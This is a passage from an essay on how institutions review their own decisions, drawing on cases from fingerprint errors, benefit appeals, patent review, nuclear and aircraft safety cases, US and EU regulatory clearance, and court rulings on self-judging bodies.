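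The prospect of review also changes what staff write. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base* summarises an inquiry into the self-evaluation system, for which the evaluators interviewed 110 managers and staff. They concluded that staff treated self-evaluation as a compliance exercise, and that candour and careful thought about failure suffered. They blamed an excessive focus on ratings, and listed the process of validating those ratings among the causes. Because the evaluators do the validating, this is partly self-criticism and deserves more weight than self-praise would. Still, they based this judgment on interviews and did not measure how much candour the Bank lost.

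A project's rating also depends on how ambitious its objectives were, because a reviewer who checks only whether the project met them can't correct for objectives that were too easy. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) reports that the average outcome rating after review rose from 3.8 out of 6 in 2013 to 4.3 in 2020 and then levelled off. It also warns that a project with modest aims, such as giving more people access to a service, can earn a good rating without evidence that their lives improved. More than a third of the projects had inadequate monitoring.

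### The fingerprint that three FBI examiners matched

Economists may never agree on the true effect of QE, but a fingerprint match is either right or wrong. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. A computer search produced a list of people with similar prints. An FBI examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two more examiners agreed.

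On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match, and in May it arrested Mayfield. He spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigates the department and the FBI from within government, examined what had gone wrong. The two men's prints were unusually alike. But after the examiners had found several matching points, they began to read features of Mayfield's clear print into the blurred one from Madrid. They explained away the differences, for instance by assuming that part of the print came from a separate touch. The second examiner knew what the first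 had concluded. When the Spanish objection arrived, the laboratory was too confident in its own skill to start again.

The laboratory's examiners seem to have believed in the match, and their confidence in the laboratory's standing made that belief harder to give up. The Inspector General did not describe the laboratory as knowingly hiding an error. Reputation can therefore do damage even when no one weighs the consequences of admitting an error, as people do in most of the economic models.

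A fingerprint expert from outside the FBI, whom the court appointed to examine the evidence for the defence, also wrongly confirmed the match. He had no earlier decision of his own to protect, but he knew what the FBI had decided.

### Examiners who judged their own cases again

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) measured how often examiners repeat their mistakes. Seventy-two examiners each judged 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier, without being told they had seen them before. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger, so they could count errors as well as changes of mind.

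The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (findings that the prints came from different people). Most of the changes were to "inconclusive", and borderline cases accounted for much of the inconsistency. The examiners repeated none of the four false identifications in the retest, but they repeated 30% of the false exclusions.

An examiner who doesn't recognise a case has no earlier verdict to defend, so the 30% roughly measures how often people repeat one kind of error just because the same evidence misleads them again. If an institution's reviewers confirmed 30% of its mistakes, an outsider could not conclude that any reviewer was hiding something.

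The result for false identifications is encouraging but rests on only four cases. If examiners repeated half of such errors, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four recurred. The participants also knew they were in a study, and some of the researchers worked for the FBI Laboratory, which had an interest in how reliable the profession looked. Even so, the contrast with the Mayfield case is suggestive. In that case, three FBI examiners agreed on a false match when the later ones knew the earlier conclusion. In the experiment, examiners who looked at the prints afresh did not repeat their own false matches.

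### Standing by a choice without an audience to fool

Reviewers who miss an error in their own decision may be honestly repeating the mistake or deliberately keeping quiet about it, but having made the decision may also change how they see the evidence. Barry Staw tested this last possibility in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment with 240 business students. Each student played a manager at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive a large sum for research and development, while the other half learned that a previous manager had made the choice. Staw then told the students that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide a further $20 million between the two divisions.

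Students who had made the first choice themselves and learned that it had gone badly gave their division about $13 million on average. The other three groups, including students who had inherited the same bad result from someone else, each averaged between $8 million and $10 million. Neither a bad result nor responsibility for the first choice was enough on its own to produce the extra spending.

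The students had no job or agency's reputation to protect. Staw proposed that people want to justify their earlier behaviour to themselves as well as to others. If so, an official who defends a failing decision may sincerely believe the defence, in which case paying that official to be honest would not help much.

The experiment separates the two motives less cleanly than this suggests. The students knew that a researcher would read their answers, and some may have wanted to look consistent. Investing more money also differs from certifying that the first investment was right, since a struggling division might really need the money. Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. The strength of Staw's design is that it holds the facts constant while changing who made the decision, which almost no study of a real institution has done.

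### Benefit decisions before and after a tribunal

Disputes over welfare benefits come closer to such a comparison because an agency and a tribunal both reconsider the same kinds of decision. In Britain, a person who disagrees with a decision about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age, must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look at it again, a step the department calls "mandatory reconsideration". A claimant who is still dissatisfied can appeal to an independent tribunal, whose panel normally includes a judge and a doctor.

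In the official statistics for 2023 and 2024, the department changed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the decisions it reconsidered, while tribunals ruled for the claimant in around two-thirds of the appeals they heard.

The cases that reach the tribunal differ from the full set that the department confirms, because people with weak cases often give up after the first refusal. A high overturn rate at the tribunal therefore doesn't show that the department misses most of its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask for reconsideration and the department changes 220 decisions. Of the other 780 people, 250 appeal and 165 of them win. The tribunal has overturned 66% of the decisions it heard, but only 21% of those that the department had confirmed. If every claimant who gave up had a bad case, the true error rate among confirmed decisions would be 21%. If many of them gave up because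 they were ill or exhausted, it would be higher. The published percentages don't show which is closer to the truth.

The tribunal also considers evidence that the department did not have. Claimants can explain in person how their condition affects them and answer the panel's questions, and some bring new medical letters. If the tribunal then reaches a different conclusion, the department's original reasoning was not necessarily mistaken.

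The department can also change its decision after a claimant appeals but before the hearing, and the appeal then usually lapses. A substantial number of appeals end this way. In these cases, the department has already refused to change the decision once, then changes it when an outsider is about to review it. This fits the prediction that an institution admits more mistakes when they are more likely to be exposed. But the appeal may also bring new evidence or send the file to a more experienced official, and either could explain the change even if reputation played no part.

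The American system suggests that factors besides independence from the agency also affect how often refusals are overturned. People who are refused Social Security disability benefits can usually ask for a reconsideration, which in recent years has succeeded in roughly one case in seven. They can then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and these judges have approved around half of the claims they decided. The judges also work for the Social Security Administration, but they have a separate role and hear the claimant in person. By then, many months may have passed and the claimant's health may have worsened.

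### A patent office that cancels its own patents

The US Patent and Trademark Office goes further in reversing itself. Its examiners grant a patent after deciding that the invention is new and not obvious. Since 2012, anyone other than the owner has been able to challenge a granted patent through inter partes review. The challenger must rely on earlier patents and publications. The office can agree to hear a challenge if it looks likely to succeed on at least one point. Three judges from the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board then decide whether the patent should stand.

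In the 2024 financial year, the office agreed to hear about two-thirds of the challenges it considered. In around 70% of the cases where the board reached a final decision, it rejected every claim it had reviewed. A patent's claims are the numbered statements that define what the owner controls. If having a stake in the office's reputation always led reviewers to protect its earlier decisions, these figures should be far lower.

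The 70% figure can't be applied to American patents as a whole. Companies filed roughly 1,300 challenges that year, while the office granted more than 300,000 patents. Challenges are expensive, so companies mostly bring them against patents that threaten them and that they think they can defeat. Many disputes also settle before the board rules.

The board still has far less reason to defend a patent than the examiner who granted it. Its judges did not make the original decision, and their professional standing depends on judging well. The challenger has often spent heavily on finding old publications that the examiner never saw, having had perhaps a couple of working days for the whole application. The board can then reject the patent without suggesting that the examiner was incompetent. It must also publish its reasons, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court. A challenger with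 money and a strong interest in exposing an unjustified defence of the office's work can therefore contest it.

This arrangement works only if the office agrees to hear the challenge, and in 2025 the office changed how it decides that. Until then, panels of the board's judges normally decided which challenges to accept. In March 2025 the office's acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, took over deciding whether to refuse a challenge for reasons other than its merits. She began to give weight to the "settled expectations" of owners whose patents had been in force for several years. In October the new director, John Squires, took over the whole decision to accept or refuse a challenge. That month the office also proposed rules that would stop many challenges to patents that had already survived a challenge elsewhere. The share of challenges that the office agreed to hear fell sharply during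 the year.

Squires argued that the old system made the board look self-interested, because judges who accepted more challenges created more work for themselves. This is a real concern, since a body whose job is finding errors has a reason to find them, whereas an institution protecting itself has a reason to overlook them. But the new system lets the director of the office that issued the patents decide which challenges to hear, and challengers generally can't appeal against a refusal. The director may have refused so many because he favours stronger protection for inventors, rather than to spare the office embarrassment. Whatever his motive, the office's reversal rate will not include errors in patents it declines to review, so a fall in cancellations would not show that its examiners had improved.

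### How much of the gap comes from reputation

In most of these comparisons, the people closest to a decision judged it more kindly than others did. The gap varies too much to summarize in a single figure. Among economists, it ranges from large to almost nothing, depending on how one treats a few extreme papers. In benefit appeals, the measured gap is enormous, but much of it could come from new evidence and from claimants who drop out.

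The patent board and the American disability judges regularly overturn decisions made in their own institution's name, which is hard to explain if the reputation of the whole institution matters most. They have different information and a different job from an official who reconsiders a refusal, and they hear arguments for reversal from people who stand to gain from it. Whether reviewers made the original decision, or know and trust the people who did, seems to matter more than whether they belong to the same agency.

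Reputation could still matter, because it also influences how an institution sets up its reviews. A body can protect its standing by sending complaints back to the original team or by refusing to reopen old decisions. These choices are made before a review begins, so comparisons of finished reviews would miss them. A better test would send similar cases to similar reviewers with the same evidence, and vary only whether an error would embarrass the reviewer's own institution. The comparison of central bankers' estimates for their own and other countries came closest to this. It found no difference, but it covered too few papers to rule one out. There is therefore much stronger evidence that people are lenient towards their own decisions than that they do this to protect a reputation.

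## The difference between writing a justification and clearing it

If people judge their own decisions too kindly, an institution can at least make them write down their reasons. A written justification sets out the claims, the evidence and the steps between them, so someone else can identify the step that fails. If the FBI examiners had recorded what they saw in the blurred Madrid print before they looked at Brandon Mayfield's, a reviewer could have counted the features they added afterwards. A dated document also makes it harder to defend a decision later with reasons that nobody had at the time.

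But as with OpenAI's case for Astra, the author chooses what to compare. Suppose an agency wants to build a large dam. It compares the dam with no dam, uses honest figures and finds that the benefits exceed the costs. A reader could check every number, find no mistakes and still not learn that a smaller dam would have done nearly as much for half the money. The agency never made that comparison, and only someone with some power over the project can force it to.

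Clearance gives another body that power, but how much it amounts to varies a great deal. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who sets the standard? A decider that chooses its own pass mark can nearly always meet it.
2. Who sees the raw evidence? A checker who sees only the decider's summary can find contradictions in it, but will miss most of what the decider left out.
3. Who can refuse? An adviser can object, but the decider is free to go ahead anyway.
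4. What happens after a refusal? The project may stop, or the decider may reword the document and try again, or a more senior official may overrule the checker.
5. Does the verdict become public? If it doesn't, outsiders learn nothing from it, and a lenient checker has little to fear.

### Safety cases in the British nuclear industry

Safety cases are structured arguments about risk, which OpenAI hopes to adapt to AI. Britain relies on them in industries where the operator knows far more about its plant than any official could. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended them for all offshore installations.

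A company that runs a nuclear power station in Britain needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and the licence requires it to have a safety case for the plant. The case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, an operator might claim that it can always shut the reactor down by lowering control rods into the core. It would then argue that the rod channels will stay straight enough even in an earthquake, and offer camera inspections, materials tests and computer models as evidence.

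Staff who did not write the case check it first, and a committee that the operator must set up advises on the most important cases. The regulator's inspectors then make their own assessment. They examine only the parts that matter most for safety or look weakest, and they can demand the underlying data and visit the site. For some steps, such as restarting a reactor after its periodic shutdown, the operator needs the regulator's formal consent.

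The law, not the operator, sets the standard. It requires the operator to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means the operator must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator publishes the principles its inspectors use to judge a case, and the operator proposes how to satisfy them.

The regulator can keep a reactor shut until it accepts the operator's safety case, as it did at Hunterston B in Scotland. EDF, the operator, shut down a reactor there for inspection in March 2018 and found more cracks in the graphite core than it had expected. It later estimated that there were more than the existing safety case allowed. EDF had to write a new case and persuade the regulator to accept it, and the reactor produced no electricity until August 2020. Even then, the regulator let it run for only about six months. The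 regulator published a summary of its reasons. Outsiders generally have to rely on such summaries because operators seldom publish a full safety case.

### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

A safety case can also pass every stage of approval without anyone testing it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. The government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

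The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up most of the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% or so unclassified, often with only a vague note that more work was needed. At the meeting where the ministry was to accept the results, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task. QinetiQ supported acceptance although it had not read BAE's reports. The ministry's project team, which was responsible for the aircraft's safety, then dealt with the remaining hazards carelessly.

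According to Haddon-Cave, a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash. The people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they saw the safety case as a way to document its safety. As in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a good reputation kept warning signs out of the review, but here it was because most of the reviewers hadn't looked for any, not because they had suppressed them.

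On paper, an outside adviser stood between the author and approval, and the ministry could refuse, but nobody with the power to refuse had examined the evidence. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticized the whole method on related grounds, warning that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

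### The White House office that clears regulations

In the United States, federal agencies write regulations and analyse their costs and benefits, and a small White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews both. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, described its role as reviewing proposed regulations "with a critical eye" (Romer, 2025, *Trump wants to change the way the White House handles government regulations*).

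OIRA's acting head set out the procedure for agencies new to it (Clark 2025, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*). An agency first sends OIRA a list of the rules it is planning. OIRA decides which are "significant", for instance because they could affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The agency then submits a complete draft of each significant rule, with its analysis. An OIRA official circulates the draft to other agencies and White House offices, collects their comments and works through them with the agency, generally within 90 days. The agency can't publish the rule until OIRA finishes its review.

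OIRA also writes much of the standard. Its guidance tells agencies how to compare costs and benefits, including how much to discount future ones. At an annual rate of 3%, a benefit of $100 million in 30 years is worth about $41 million today, but at 7% it is worth about $13 million. A rule that costs $25 million now and yields that benefit would therefore pass at the lower rate and fail at the higher one. The guidance asks agencies to report results at both rates.

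OIRA can return a rule if the analysis is poor, if the analysis doesn't support the rule, or if the rule conflicts with the president's policies and priorities. It sends the agency a letter explaining why. It generally publishes these letters but, as Clark explains, uses them mostly as a last resort. Agencies usually make changes during the review or withdraw the rule. A public website then shows the dates and a brief outcome such as "Concluded with Change", but the drafts and comments exchanged by officials can stay confidential.

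Legally, the agency still makes the decision. But OIRA belongs to the Office of Management and Budget, which also reviews the agencies' budget requests, so few agencies ignore its suggestions.

The prospect of this review affects how agencies write their justifications. Jennifer Nou, a legal scholar who had worked at OIRA, argued in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013) that agencies avoid reversals by making review more difficult. OIRA then reviewed about 500 to 700 rules a year, so it could not study them all closely. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, an agency can split a rule into smaller parts, decline to put a figure on some costs, or submit the draft just before a legal deadline. It can also set up its own office of economists to find weaknesses before the review. After a court struck down one of its rules in 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission,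 which regulates financial markets, hired more economists. The threat of refusal can lead agencies to improve their analysis, but also to make it harder to check.

### Wagner's criticism of OIRA

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that OIRA's review can serve political ends under cover of technical detail. *A Place for Agency Expertise* (Wagner, 2015) draws on her study of the national air quality standards set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OIRA typically made several dozen changes to a rule, most of them technical. At least two rules came out of its review requiring about 20% fewer air monitors. For several others, the EPA kept no record of what had changed. OIRA's suggestions often arrived after outside scientists and the public had commented. At the time of the article, the office had about two scientists on staff.

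A technical change isn't necessarily political. In one EPA summary of research on flame retardants, OIRA's staff added a warning that the sample was very small. The warning may have been fair, but someone who read only the finished summary couldn't know that it came from the White House, or ask what had prompted it. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, has argued that the office mostly passes on the views of specialists in other agencies. Wagner replies that such views still bypass the scientific and public review required of the agency's own analysis. She also acknowledges that the records don't show how much most of the changes mattered, so her study establishes that OIRA alters technical material, but not how often it does so for political reasons.

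The clearest conflict was over economic costs. In 2011, OIRA sent back EPA rules on ozone, mainly because of worries about the economy, according to Wagner. But the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. The EPA thus had to get its rules cleared on economic grounds that it could not legally use to justify them.

Wagner accepts that an elected president should influence the policy choices in a regulation, and she recognises that agencies have reasons to hide such choices in their own technical work. She objects to secrecy and to White House staff rewriting the science. If OIRA rewrites part of an agency's analysis and then clears it, the office has approved some of its own work. This is the accountants' self-review threat, but here it arises because the reviewer has taken on some of the writing.

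### Clearance for agencies that were once independent

Congress created some agencies, such as the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to work with some independence from the president, and for decades they did not have to send their rules to OIRA. President Trump changed this with an executive order in February 2025. The order's stated purpose is to ensure presidential "supervision and control" of the whole executive branch (Federal Register, 2025). It exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy, but not its regulation of banks. The nuclear commission must now submit both rules and guidance so that OIRA can decide whether they are significant (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

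In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of such agencies at will, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. The government's regulatory plan of 4 July was the first to include these agencies' rules (The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Aims to Eliminate a Record Number of Regulations*, 2026). Agency heads who disagree with OIRA now have to consider the risk of being dismissed as well as the effect on their budgets.

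The review also comes before the agency's own members decide. Goodwin's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings For Review* (2026) reports that the SEC sent OIRA three major sets of proposals in August 2026 and that its commissioners will vote on them only after the review. Agencies may not make substantive changes once OIRA has finished, but members of the Federal Communications Commission sometimes edit a draft before adopting it. Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (2025) found it unclear how the two procedures could fit together.

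A president can also influence an agency without any formal review. Hindustan Times' *Inside Trump's Takeover of the American Regulatory Machine* describes a meeting in which Trump and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission discussed a merger between two advertising companies. Trump called a friend who opposed the merger and let him make his case. The friend disputes parts of this account, and the chairman allowed the merger anyway. OIRA's review at least leaves a public record of its dates and outcome, whereas people learned of this call only because someone told a reporter.

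An outsider who wants to know whether a rule is sound should therefore be careful with OIRA's verdict, because the office has reason to stop a sound rule that conflicts with the president's programme and to pass an unsound one that advances it. The verdict can still be good evidence of whether the rule fits what an elected president wants, which supporters of the 2025 order regard as the main point.

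### The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, keeps the check on a justification more separate from the decision. Before the Commission proposes a major law, the responsible department usually writes an impact assessment that compares the options. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board then judges the quality of the assessment, but doesn't decide whether the law is a good idea.

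The Board has nine members: a senior Commission official as chair, four other high-level officials and four outside experts. According to the European Commission, they work on the Board full-time, have no other policy duties and serve for three years. They can't seek a second term, so they have no reason to please anyone to get reappointed. The officials may still expect to return to departments whose work they have judged.

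A department needs a positive opinion from the Board, with or without reservations, before its proposal can go forward. If the opinion is negative, the department must revise the assessment and resubmit it. If the second opinion is also negative, only one particular vice-president of the Commission can bring the proposal to the full group of commissioners, who then decide whether to go ahead. The Commission publishes the assessment and the Board's opinions once it has adopted the proposal, so outsiders can see when politicians have overruled the Board.

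The Board often refuses to clear drafts, and in 2016 and 2017 it gave around two in five draft impact assessments a negative first opinion. More recently, it rejected a draft assessment for the Digital Networks Act, a proposed law on telecommunications. In another opinion on the same assessment, discussed in December 2025, it told the department to remove inconsistencies and analyse all four identified problems in a uniform way (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act*, 2025). With criticism this specific, a department knows what to correct, but a second attempt also gives a weak assessment another chance to pass. Suppose the Board mistakenly passes a bad assessment 20% of the time. If the department submits it twice without improving it, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that it passes rises to 36%.

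The Board has less power over evaluations, in which the European Commission reviews its own past work on laws already in force. The Commission allows a department to publish an evaluation even after a negative opinion. The Board examined 50 impact assessments and eight evaluations in 2023, and gave more of the evaluations negative opinions than before, according to its *RSB Annual Report 2023*. The quality of evaluations then fell to an all-time low in 2024, according to Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025). One frequent fault was that the conclusions didn't properly reflect the evidence.

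One argument against letting the Board block evaluations is that a department could then hide an embarrassing one by writing it badly. Outsiders also learn more when a weak evaluation is published with the Board's criticism than when neither is published. However, if the Board can't block evaluations, a department that prefers a flattering conclusion can keep it and accept the criticism.

Other European governments have similar checkers. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee lists the assessments it has judged not "fit for purpose" (*Red rated RPC opinions (since May 2015)*), but ministers decide whether to proceed. Sweden's council, Regelrådet, found 41% of the impact assessments it judged in 2025 acceptable, down from around 60% in recent years (*Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise*, 2026). We can't tell from these rates which government reasons best,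 because each checker applies its own standard to a different selection of cases.

These bodies can judge an assessment only if someone writes one. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several laws it considered urgent. The Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment for one of them, which reduced companies' sustainability reporting duties.

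### The Klamath River and the science that did not reach the conclusion

A dispute over water in the Klamath Basin, on the border of Oregon and California, shows how a justification can fail while the decision remains defensible. During a drought in 2001, two federal wildlife agencies concluded that farmers' use of water threatened protected fish. They said Upper Klamath Lake had to stay high enough for two species of sucker, and the river below it needed enough flow for coho salmon. The government closed the gates of an irrigation canal. Angry farmers forced the gates open on 29 June and repeatedly reopened them over the following days, until US marshals dispersed the crowd, according to Ruhl and Salzman's *In Defense of Regulatory Peer Review*.

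The government then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies of Sciences, to examine the agencies' reasoning. Its committee supported most of the measures to protect the suckers but found "no substantial scientific foundation" for requiring higher lake levels or river flows. The largest recent die-offs of suckers, for example, had not happened in the years when the lake was lowest. The agency that ran the irrigation system had proposed a plan that could have let the lake fall below its recent range, and the committee found no scientific support for that either.

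In March 2002, two cabinet secretaries opened the gates in front of news cameras. They treated the committee's report almost as a clearance, although the committee had no power to permit or refuse anything. It had found only that the agencies' evidence did not establish that taking more water would harm the fish, not that taking more water was safe.

Ruhl and Salzman point out that the committee never condemned the decision to close the gates, which might have been justified as policy. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species. A careful official could keep water in the lake because nobody knew how much the fish needed. The agencies' mistake was to present this judgment about acceptable risk as a scientific finding. Had they written that the evidence was uncertain and that the law favoured caution, the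 committee would have had much less to object to.

The committee in turn faced heavy criticism. Critics, some of them scientists working for groups with an interest in the water, argued that it had demanded stronger proof than a law meant to protect species requires. The criticism grew in September 2002, when tens of thousands of salmon died in the lower Klamath and many people blamed low flows. Most of the dead fish were Chinook rather than coho, and disease in a crowded, warm river killed them, so the deaths did not settle whether the agencies' original argument was right. Ruhl was a member of the committee, so his later defence of this kind of review is partly a defence of his own work.

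Much of the disagreement was about who should set the standard. The committee asked whether the data supported the agencies' claims, while the critics asked whether the agencies had been cautious enough, so the two sides could have agreed on every measurement and still reached different verdicts.

An outsider should therefore lose some confidence in a decision when its justification fails, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose that 80% of an agency's decisions are sound, and that it writes a good justification for 80% of its sound decisions and 40% of its unsound ones. If a reliable reviewer finds a justification inadequate, the chance that the decision is sound falls from 80% to about 57%, so it is still more likely to be sound than not. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, for example, agreed with a company's conclusion about risk but found the evidence for it inadequate.

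A convincing justification can also support a bad decision. In 1953, the makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, repeatedly pressurised a section of its cabin to see how long the metal would last. It survived more than 15,000 cycles, far more than any Comet in service had flown. Early the next year, two of the aircraft broke up in the air, one after about 1,300 flights and the other after about 900. Investigators concluded that the makers had unintentionally strengthened the test section by testing it earlier at very high pressure. Someone who read only the main result would have been reassured. A checker would have needed the full history of the test section, and a reason to ask for it, to find the flaw.

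Nobody knows how often agencies claim more than their evidence supports, as the Klamath agencies did. Ruhl and Salzman sent a survey to 900 American environmental lawyers. The 158 who gave usable answers expressed deep mistrust of how agencies use science, but lawyers who meet agencies mainly in disputes may see an unusually large share of the bad cases. Ruhl and Salzman proposed that outside scientists review a random selection of decisions. That would give a fair estimate of how many justifications fail, but not of how many decisions were wrong, because the reviewers would judge only the science and many decisions also rest on policy.

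## Moving the checker outside, and who appoints and pays it

Ruhl and Salzman's random reviews would need reviewers from outside the agency. The usual argument for outsiders is the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should judge their own case." Courts apply it strictly when money is involved. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case earned a fee only if he convicted. Courts are much more lenient when the same institution investigates someone and then decides the case.

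### Why one board could investigate and decide

In 1973 Wisconsin's medical board, whose members were practising doctors, investigated Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee. It looked into whether he had practised under another name, split fees and let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. After a closed hearing that Larkin's lawyer attended, the board planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the second hearing, ruling that Larkin was entitled to an independent decision-maker.

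The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). It presumed that officials who judge cases are honest and required anyone who objects to show an intolerably high risk of bias. A financial interest or personal abuse from the person on trial can be enough to show that risk, but having investigated the case is not enough by itself.

The Court considered the risk that board members would become "psychologically wedded to their complaints" and avoid appearing to have made a mistake. It thought the risk acceptable, partly because the board was answering two different questions. The board needed only probable cause to bring charges, but it had to hear both sides and weigh all the evidence before suspending the licence. It could therefore clear Larkin without admitting that it had been wrong to charge him.

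This reasoning is much weaker when a body has to answer the same question twice. If a regulator certifies that a product is safe and later has to decide again, a change of mind looks like a correction unless new evidence has appeared. The Court also cited a 1962 case closer to this situation, in which an appeals court allowed the Civil Aeronautics Board to rule on whether to suspend a pilot's airline rating after the Board had publicly blamed him for a crash.

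The Court was deciding what the Constitution forbids, not how far an outsider should believe the board. It presumed the board was honest and cited no figures on how often boards clear the people they charge. Staw's experiment, published the following year, gives some reason for doubt, because his students stuck with failing choices more when they had made those choices themselves.

Many agencies partly separate investigating from deciding anyway. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, bars employees who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on the decision, but exempts agency heads. After losing in the lower court, Wisconsin's board began assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others out of it. This took few resources and left the decision with doctors.

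*Withrow* is still the accepted view, according to *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, but a later ruling raises a question about it. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a state judge should not have sat in a man's case because the judge, as a prosecutor decades earlier, had personally approved seeking the death penalty against him. The ruling did not mention agencies, but agency heads often approve charges and later decide whether the agency has proved them.

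### What separation costs

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the maxim "no one should be a judge in their own case" is at best a half-truth. He points out that public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers, sometimes for good reasons. Sometimes this is unavoidable. Every federal judge has a stake in judicial pay, so when a dispute about it reached the Supreme Court in 1980, the only judges who could decide it had an interest in the outcome. The arrangement can also be deliberate. Each house of Congress judges the elections and qualifications of its own members because a president or court with that power could use it against the legislature.

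Separation can also reduce the expertise behind an agency's decisions. The people who investigated a case usually know most about it, and a second group has to learn it from the beginning, which takes time and money. Vermeule therefore treats impartiality as one good among several, to be weighed against these losses.

In the first section's hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 decisions were sound, and the independent checker stopped 120 more unsound decisions than the self-checker did, but also 32 more sound ones. That makes the independent checker the better choice unless blocking a sound decision does far more harm than letting an unsound one go ahead. If 990 of the 1,000 decisions were sound, the independent checker would stop only six more unsound decisions and about 40 more sound ones. Even if its work were free, it would be worth having only if an unsound decision did more than 6.6 times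 as much harm as blocking a sound one. Outside checking is therefore easiest to justify where errors are common or very harmful, and hardest for routine decisions that are nearly always right.

One difficulty with Vermeule's approach is that someone has to weigh the costs and benefits. An agency asked whether it should give up the power to judge itself will know all the costs and have reason to exaggerate them. A flat ban is cruder, but it gives an interested party less room to argue for its own exemption.

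### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to regulate its safety. The commission kept its regulatory staff apart from its development staff, but the regulators depended on the development side for much of their safety research.

The arrangement drew criticism in the early 1970s. Reactors needed an emergency system to flood an overheating core with water if a pipe broke, but in small-scale tests in Idaho most of the water escaped before reaching the core. The commission held more than a year of hearings on its standards for these systems, and experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted them. Critics concluded that a body committed to building reactors was a poor judge of whether they were safe.

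In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate agency, whose work passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC had its own research office, so it no longer had to rely on the promoters for evidence. But it inherited most of its staff and rules from the old commission, and became responsible for reactors the old commission had licensed.

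After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which was preoccupied with licensing new plants. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve had stuck in the same way at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency water. The plant was running at low power and escaped serious damage, but nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned the lesson. Removing the duty to promote nuclear power, as Congress had done, could not by itself make the regulator good at finding faults in plants it considered safe.

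The companies that the NRC regulates pay for most of its work through fees. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the fees are compulsory and a company can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

Recent reforms have brought the NRC closer to promoting nuclear power without formally reuniting regulation and promotion. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He dismissed one of its commissioners the following month. Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, the remaining commissioners have known that he can dismiss them too.

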